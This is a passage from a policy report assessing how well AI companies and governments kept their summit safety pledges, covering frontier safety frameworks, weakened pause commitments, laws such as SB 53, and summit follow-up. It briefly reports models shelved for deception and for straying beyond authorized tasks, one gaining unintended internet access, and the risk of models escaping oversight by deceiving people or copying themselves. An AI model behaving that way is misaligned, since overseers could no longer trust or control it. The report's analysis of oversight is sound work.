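The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that ten had failed to publicly fulfill every part of the pledge, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

The Midas Project's tally is harsher than METR's because it assessed what the documents said as well as whether they existed. It judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. Meta kept the promise that had a deadline, publishing its framework a week early, but it commits to some security measures only as far as they are "commercially practicable", a condition that doesn't appear in the Seoul text. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

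METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) offers a way to check the contents without grading them. It records which elements appear in each of the 12 frameworks, and METR updated the count that December:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
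| Internal or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no thresholds in either December or March. The Seoul promise covers both developing and deploying a dangerous model, so a framework needs conditions for halting each. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both, in December and again in March.

The next table applies the three-point scale to each of these standards. The scores are this report's, not METR's or the Midas Project's. In the Midas row, the six companies that fulfilled every part count as full, the six that received an F count as none, and the other four count as partial.

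| Standard | Full | Partial | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework (METR's list) | 12 | 2 | 6 | 65% |
| The same, with xAI's draft as partial | 11 | 3 | 6 | 63% |
| The same, with IBM and Samsung as none | 12 | 0 | 8 | 60% |
| The same, for the original 16 signatories only | 10 | 2 | 4 | 69% |
| Framework has thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 | 8 | 6 | 50% |
| Fulfilled every part (Midas Project) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 50% |

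Treating the borderline documents more or less strictly changes the score by only a few points. Judging the frameworks by their content lowers it by 15 points, but even this tests only whether a company has written a rule, which is much easier than following it.

### Can anyone tell when a model crosses a threshold?

The thresholds are mostly qualitative. For example, the threshold Anthropic used in 2025 for weapons of mass destruction was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them. Careful testers could disagree about whether a model does that. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because the science is young and the company wants flexibility. xAI relies more on standard test scores, which are easier to check but may be a poor guide to what a real attacker could do.

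*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. This falls short of a footnote in the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess a breach.

The thresholds have still had some practical use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off their early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. Most frameworks specify the next step, usually stronger protections before release. But each company decides for itself whether its protections are sufficient.

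The frameworks also keep changing. OpenAI's first version covered persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons, among other risks. For the second version, from April 2025, METR lists only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Both changes are consistent with the Seoul text, which doesn't list the risks a framework must cover.

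### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a model card, which reports a model's abilities and safety tests. That August, in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

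Whether Google kept its Seoul pledge depends on how one reads the text. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations. They did not promise to publish the report before the release. Google could therefore have kept the pledge even though its critics considered the report three weeks late. But a report that appears after the release can't help the public judge beforehand whether the model is safe to release. Critics could quote the pledge, which may have made the delay more embarrassing, but it did not stop Google from releasing the model before the report.

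xAI published a draft framework for the Paris deadline, which was enough for METR to include the company on its list. It promised a revised version within three months but released the final version in August 2025, about three months late. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect that same month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code. The company may therefore have finished the framework more because of European law than because of the Seoul pledge.

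### If rivals do not stop

The promise to stop could cost a company the most, and it is the one companies have most clearly weakened. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The index reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

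Some companies now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do, though the Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' conduct. In its February 2025 framework, published in time for the Paris summit, Google DeepMind already said that it might not adopt some measures unless other developers did the same. The second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust requirements in response to competitors.

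These four companies are among the six that had both kinds of halting condition in METR's count. The index did not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. METR and the institute measure different things. METR still counted OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2025, after both had revised their frameworks, because the revised versions described circumstances in which the companies would halt. The institute's reviewers objected to how easily a company could get out of its commitment to halt.

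Anthropic made the most explicit change. Its original 2023 framework said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company replaced that framework on February 24, 2026. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, recommendations for the whole industry, and a new requirement for regular risk reports with outside review.

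Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

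This is a serious argument, but it depends on facts that are hard to establish. A pause by one leading company does little good if rivals quickly overtake it and ignore its example, but it could do a lot of good if rivals are well behind or if governments or other companies would follow. The Seoul pledge was supposed to reduce this problem, because 20 companies had promised to stop under similar conditions and none would have to act entirely alone. But DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, and no signatory could verify what the others were doing. If every company will stop only when the others do, nobody has to go first, and the institute's reviewers think this encourages a collective race to the bottom.

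It is also roughly what Downs and his co-authors would have predicted for a costly promise that carries no penalty.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. That view is reasonable if the standard is Anthropic's own 2023 framework, but the case is weaker under the Seoul text, which lets a company's approach change if the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic (2026) did so in a post on the day of the change. It also publishes marked-up copies of later revisions, of which there had been four by July. If this counts as compliance, the promise to stop hardly constrains companies, since a company can keep it by announcing that it no longer applies.

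OpenAI may have broken the promise to be open about revisions, which is one of the easiest in the text to keep. Longterm Wiki, which compiles information from other sources, says that in April 2025 the company removed a provision from its framework without listing the removal among the changes.

### Models that companies held back

Companies did delay or withhold models in 2026, so their conduct sometimes matched the promise to stop even as they weakened it.

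In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks on them. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Withholding Mythos and adding safeguards to its successor is close to what the Seoul text asks for, and Anthropic did this a few months after dropping its pledge to pause. Within days of the release, the export controls that preceded the Evian summit forced the company to suspend Fable 5, so the most abrupt withdrawal of a model that year resulted from a legal order.

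OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks in August. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

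Neither decision depended on the Seoul pledge. OpenAI paused work in September because of a particular incident and resumed within two weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems reportedly included deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. Neither belongs to the three kinds of risk that METR listed for OpenAI's framework in December 2025, so the company seems to have applied its own standard, which went beyond its published thresholds. Seoul could still have had an indirect effect by helping make it normal for companies to test models against a standard and hold back the ones that fail.

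Anthropic also announced on November 30 that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as voluntary moves toward the laws he proposes. His essay mainly argues for legislation, which would bind Anthropic's rivals as well.

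Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news and that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Investors evidently didn't think a short delay would do much harm. A better test of the promise would be a company stopping for many months while a competitor released a stronger model, and no company has done that.

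### How open the companies are

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. At the time, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to pay for outside reviews of their compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives a rough idea of progress. Two years after Seoul, it lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their frameworks, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry rests on its own survey answer, which no outsider has confirmed. According to the index, almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

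Anthropic has gone further than the others in publishing goals that outsiders can follow. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 promise to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's reward program for outside testers. The company reported that it finished on October 6, 2026, about three months early. The promise was specific and fairly demanding, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

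### From pledge to law

Parts of the Seoul pledge are now legal duties in some places. The company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic wrote the first framework before Seoul, so the idea did not come from the summit. But the number of companies with frameworks rose from three to 12 within a year, and legislatures can more easily require what most large developers already do.

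California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar requirement. The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on developers whose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk. They must show that they comply, either by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, or in some other way.

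| Seoul promise | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Required by law | Create one before selling a model |
| Set thresholds | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Define measurable levels of risk, including one that the model has not reached |
| Stop if risks are too high | Follow the company's own framework | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
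| Be open | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents within two to 15 days |

The laws improve on the pledge most in reporting, where they replace a general promise of openness with deadlines set in days. They do much less to strengthen the promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks are too high. California requires companies to follow their own frameworks but does not ban any model for being too dangerous, so it does not require a developer to stop if its framework has no firm rule for stopping. The duty to publish and follow a framework also applies only to large developers, which probably leaves out smaller signatories such as Inflection and 01.AI.

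A law like California's SB 53 can encourage weak frameworks. Before 2026, a company that broke a strict promise risked only some embarrassment. Now a large developer in California can face penalties for breaking its own rules, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer ones. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, and it has a separate compliance document for the California and EU rules. The company cited competition, and the timing may be a coincidence, but the incentive applies to every developer that has to publish a framework.

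There is also evidence that the laws have helped. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It still criticized the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who can stop a release.

### Signatories and non-signatories

All 12 companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. That sounds like strong evidence for signing, but companies that already planned to write a framework had the most reason to sign, which is the selection effect again. The institute's index allows a slightly better comparison, because two of its nine companies did not sign and two others signed but published nothing:

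| Group | Companies | Grades for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and published | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | B−, C+, C, C−, D |
| Signed, published nothing | Z.ai, Mistral | D−, F |
| Did not sign | Alibaba, DeepSeek | D−, F |

Signatories that published nothing got the same two grades as the companies that never signed. On this evidence, outsiders could learn nothing about a company's safety practices from its signature until the company published a framework. However, the sample is very small, and the reviewers gave companies a little credit just for signing commitments of this kind.

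Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. The Seoul text has no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while it was releasing its own weights.

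Signing the EU code is no better a guide to whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign but has published a framework and has a higher grade than Mistral, which signed in full.

Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, those companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterward. Chinese regulations also require developers to register public-facing models and pass a security assessment, although the rules focus more on content and ordinary security than on catastrophes. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not among the 20 Seoul signatories, released a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI as a model for others. It sets "red lines" for biological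 threats, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Z.ai told the institute's researchers more than most of its Chinese peers did, but the reviewers criticized it for leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance. A change in Chinese rules would probably affect companies that rely on such guidance more than signing another international pledge would. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. That requirement would cover the three Chinese signatories that missed the Paris deadline, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

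## What governments promised at the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits

Governments promised much less at these summits than the companies that signed at Seoul, which at least named a document and a date. Most of what governments adopted describes the benefits and risks of AI without committing anyone to act. The table shows who endorsed each summit's main texts and which promises had a date. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the references to AI safety in the four main declarations.

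| Summit | Endorsers | References to safety | Promises with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 14 (leaders' text) | Propose thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit (ministers' text) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | None |
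| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | None |

The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the pledges stopped including dates. Similarly, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties seemed to have weaker effects when more countries negotiated them. But each host chose a different subject, which could also explain the missing dates.

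### Bletchley: another meeting and a scientific report

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments made four promises about the future:

- to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI, and to bring in more countries
- to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety
- to keep up a global dialogue on AI
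- to meet again in 2024.

Governments "resolved" to do the first three, and the Toronto researchers who score G7 promises would probably count that verb as a commitment. Governments only "looked forward" to the fourth, another summit, but it is the easiest to check. It was also the least demanding, because the next hosts were already settled, as the UK government (2023) announced on the Bletchley summit's opening day. Britain and South Korea held the Seoul summit six months later.

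The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The declaration mentions only a research network, but a statement by the summit's chair, which the UK government published on November 2, 2023, records the agreement. The result was the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of experts under Bengio reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026).

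The report is probably the best example of something that exists because of a summit. Other institutions might eventually have produced a similar review, but a UN panel with a comparable task did not publish its first report until July 2026.

On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies issued a separate statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). China was not among them. The participants only "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together, but Singh and colleagues interpret this as an agreement that governments would test new models before release. By the end of 2024, two of the ten companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let the US government's institute test their models directly.

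### Two Seoul aims with the same deadline

Ministers met in Seoul on May 22, 2024. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) set out two aims for the period before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

The first was for Bengio's panel to publish its full report. The second concerned thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model would be too dangerous to develop or release without extra safeguards. Ministers gave the examples of a model that meaningfully helps people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris.

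Bengio's panel published its report about two weeks before the Paris summit, but the thresholds never appeared. The Paris statement neither contains thresholds nor mentions the plan to develop them. Its signatories merely "noted" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. The aim seems to have lapsed without any government announcing it.

In their Seoul statement, ministers promised only a plan, with an ambition, to develop proposals for consideration. The UK government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used firmer language, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Judged by the press release, the promise was broken, but a lenient analyst working from the statement could give partial credit for a few exploratory talks.

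The two aims had the same deadline and signatories, so those cannot explain why only one succeeded. The report had a chair, a team of authors and an interim edition to build on, while nobody was in charge of the thresholds. France, the next host, also had its own priorities and was not obliged to finish what ministers had started in Seoul.

The report was also an easier task than the thresholds. Experts could write it without governments agreeing on its conclusions, whereas shared thresholds would have required governments to agree on something that could hold back their own companies. The comparison therefore suggests that having a team with a clear task helps, but the difference may be partly or wholly due to the report being easier. Companies later wrote their own thresholds, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, but no group of governments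 from the Seoul list has adopted a common set of thresholds.

### What became of the safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Singh and colleagues credit the "Bletchley effect" with leading Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU to set them up. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the same month as the summit, too soon for the declaration to have caused them. Preparing for the summit may have prompted them, much as the Nuclear Security Summits gave governments a deadline for having something to announce.

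At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, and to "strive" to build networks between them (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They also issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers made more specific plans to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing.

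A network of institutes existed by January 2025, when Velasco and colleagues urged the summits' organizers to work with it regularly. According to Anthropic, the British institute shared its test results on an Anthropic model with its American counterpart, which is at least one example of the cooperation leaders had in mind.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the federal standards agency. According to Singh and colleagues, such institutes used to concentrate on managing AI risks more generally and coordinating safety measures across borders. They now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set global standards, and test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

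Neither government broke its pledge, because the Seoul leaders had promised to support safety institutes "and/or other relevant institutions", which covers almost any successor. Much of the original purpose has also survived. Biological weapons were the first severe risk the Seoul ministers named, and the renamed institutes still test for them. International cooperation is more at risk, since an institute that works mainly on national security may have less it can share.

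Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them. Unlike a summit declaration, an institute has its own staff and budget, so abolishing it takes a decision. The thresholds could lapse without any decision.

### Paris: two refusals and a promise already made elsewhere

The signatories of the Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) mostly described work already under way. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, had "launched" a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. Signatories recognized a need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and said they would "continue the work on AI transparency". The Washington think tank CSIS judged in *France's AI Action Summit* that the statement contained comparatively few concrete actions and no substantial commitments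 on the environment.

In their clearest promise, the signatories "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations, and both now exist. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) in July 2026, and the dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

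This promise would probably earn full marks on the Toronto scale, but it is weak evidence that the Paris summit achieved anything, because the UN General Assembly had already agreed to both bodies in its Global Digital Compact. The Paris signatories pointed this out themselves.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. The British government thought it did too little to clarify global governance or address national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and then criticized countries that wanted burdensome regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a *Times* report that the US had wanted no references to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the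 United Nations but not existential risk.

Two refusals in one year suggest that governments read these texts and care somewhat about what they sign. This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that compliance is high partly because governments can stay out of agreements they dislike. Because of the refusals, the compliance record for Paris also excludes the country where most frontier AI companies are based.

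### New Delhi: taking note

A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The declaration had 88 endorsements when the summit closed, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) now has 92 entries. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, but the official total already includes those two, so it covers 90 countries.

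In the declaration, governments "take note of" an initiative six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Under the Toronto rules, "note" does not create a commitment, so most of the declaration would not be scored. In the two sentences about the future, governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to imagine how a government could break either promise.

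The news outlet GDN Online reported that analysts had expected this because of the summit's broad focus and the vague promises at earlier ones. The US delegation was able to endorse the declaration while strongly opposing any mechanism for governing AI globally at the same summit, because the declaration includes no such mechanism.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued in March that the UN dialogue would determine whether the New Delhi principles became enforceable global standards. That is a lot to expect of the dialogue. Singh and colleagues see little interest in a global AI watchdog, especially among the leading AI countries, and the principles would need much firmer wording to be enforceable.

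Some of the initiatives that governments noted do exist, though. The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have worked in practice, with details of what each one cost and required so that other countries can copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that African countries are now piloting. Singh and colleagues think the collection could easily become outdated without continuous curation, a permanent institution to run it and stable funding. They also suggest adding projects that failed. Another initiative, a charter on wider access to the basic resources for building AI, has the support of 25 countries and international organizations, far fewer than the 92 that took note of it.

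The easiest New Delhi promise to check is the target India's government announced of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. Like the "house gifts" at the Nuclear Security Summits, it is one government's promise about its own conduct, with a number and a date. India would probably have pursued the target even without a summit.

### The two company pledges from New Delhi

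Companies made a new set of promises in New Delhi, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), from a consultancy, also lists Google, Microsoft and Cohere. They made two pledges:

1. **Usage data**: develop better measures of how people use AI across the economy, and publish anonymized, aggregated findings by the next summit.
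2. **Languages**: improve how they test AI systems in different languages, cultures and local settings.

Neither commitment concerns severe risks. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister introduced "two significant commitments" but then read out four, the last three of which were versions of the pledge on languages.

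The first pledge is not due until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Checking whether a company has published something should be simple, but judging whether the publication is useful should be much harder. A page of charts showing a chatbot's most common uses could satisfy the pledge. Economists trying to find out which jobs AI is changing would need a breakdown by occupation and country, with the same definitions at every company.

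The second pledge has no deadline, but some signatories are already active. At the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organizations, including Adalat AI. Sarvam launched models covering 22 Indian languages, and Cohere launched models covering more than 70 languages. But these companies must have started their projects months before they signed anything, and Sarvam would have tested its models in Indian languages anyway because its business depends on them. The selection effect seems as strong here as anywhere in the AI record. The pledge may demand more of Meta or Amazon.

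The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima reporting system. That system is a poor fit because its questionnaire mainly covers how organizations manage risks, not how many people use their products or in which languages. Participation is also patchy, and Meta, which signed the New Delhi pledges, had not filed a report by the end of November 2026.

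### Who follows up

The way the summits are organized makes promises likely to lapse. Each host sets the agenda, invites the participants and runs the negotiations with its own staff. The series has no permanent secretariat to keep records or remind governments of their promises, so nobody is responsible for unfinished ones when a new host takes over. None of the four declarations requires a government to report on its progress.

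In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed six reforms:

- **Interim meetings** of ministers and technical experts between the annual summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.
- **A small permanent staff** that would work alongside a team from the host country.
- **Two tracks**, one for a core group of leading AI countries to discuss the most advanced systems, and one for a wider group to discuss AI in the public interest. Leading AI companies would join the first, possibly as observers.
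- **Earlier choice of hosts**, through bids two years in advance.
- **A shared agenda** covering several years, with the previous, current and next hosts working together.
- **Regular contact** with the United Nations and the network of safety institutes.

In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues note that the series has grown and that governments have announced hosts through 2028, which partly achieves the fourth reform. But the series still relies on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and they think this limits its long-term effect on policy. They again call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings.

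An interim meeting in autumn 2024 to review progress on the Seoul thresholds would probably have helped, because someone would have had to say who was drafting the proposals. A government might still have dropped the aim, but it would have had to do so in front of the others. When Dutch and Norwegian ministers missed their North Sea targets, they at least had to publish the figures.

The reforms would still not penalize governments for breaking promises, so they would resemble the reporting stage of Responsible Care and lack the pressure from banks that gives FATF's grey list its force. Having two tracks would also be controversial. A small group could agree on more demanding promises, but India presented its summit as an answer to this kind of arrangement, in which the countries and companies that build frontier models set the rules for everyone else. The July 2026 update defends its proposals,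 including the two tracks, as a way to prevent growing public engagement from displacing sustained work on governing frontier AI.

Outsiders could do some of the tracking in the meantime. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, announced in *Building Momentum* that it would track progress on the commitments from all four summits. It planned to discuss progress with other organizations at the UN dialogue and another UN meeting in Geneva that July. The announcement gave no date for publishing results and no method for deciding whether a commitment had been kept. The choice of method could greatly affect the results, since a tracker that counted "take note of" as a commitment would rate New Delhi very highly.

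Partnership on AI would also be assessing some of its own partners. Its findings could still be right, but King and Lenox's work on the chemical industry is a reason to want a tracker that is more independent of the companies. The next natural deadline is the Geneva summit, which Swiss officials hoped to hold in the second quarter of 2027. They had not fixed a date when they spoke at an event described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

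### Shared knowledge and contacts

Supporters of the summits can reasonably object that checking individual promises overlooks the summits' wider effects. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the summits had raised awareness of how fast AI was advancing, led some countries to make AI governance a priority and strengthened safety teams' position inside companies. They also pointed to the EU's code of practice, which built on commitments from the summits.

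A scorecard of pledges would give Bletchley full marks for the report and the next meeting. It would miss that American and Chinese officials discussed catastrophic risks in the same room, and that testers in London and Washington got to know each other well enough to exchange results. The North Sea conferences offer some evidence from outside AI that summits can have effects beyond their pledges. Skjærseth found that they sped up binding decisions in other bodies, which scoring only the ministers' own targets would have missed.

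The people making this case know the summits well but also have a stake in them. Bengio co-wrote both papers and leads the report that the first paper lists among the summits' achievements. The 2025 memo also drew on a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits.

The main problem with the argument is that almost nothing could count against it, since any meeting produces contacts and any report adds to knowledge. To be worth much, the claim has to identify something that governments did differently as a result. The Seoul ministers' own list, which included shared evaluation datasets and common guidelines for testing, provides a fair test. If the institutes now use the same tests and accept one another's results, the contacts have been useful, whatever happened to the declarations. Anthropic's account of the British and American institutes sharing results is one such case, but it dates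 from before both were reorganized.

In the same paragraph as the thresholds, the ministers also wrote of the need to turn their "collective understanding" into proactive measures. The thresholds were supposed to be those measures. Bengio's panel has supplied the understanding by publishing two full editions of its report on time.

In 2025, Velasco and colleagues justified the summit series on the ground that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable AI systems. That argument is strongest for Bletchley and Seoul. The New Delhi declaration did not mention safety, more than 500,000 people attended that summit, and by then the UN was preparing its own dialogue and scientific report. The officials who test frontier models may still learn a lot from one another, but most of that now happens between their institutes, and they could keep meeting even if the summits stopped.
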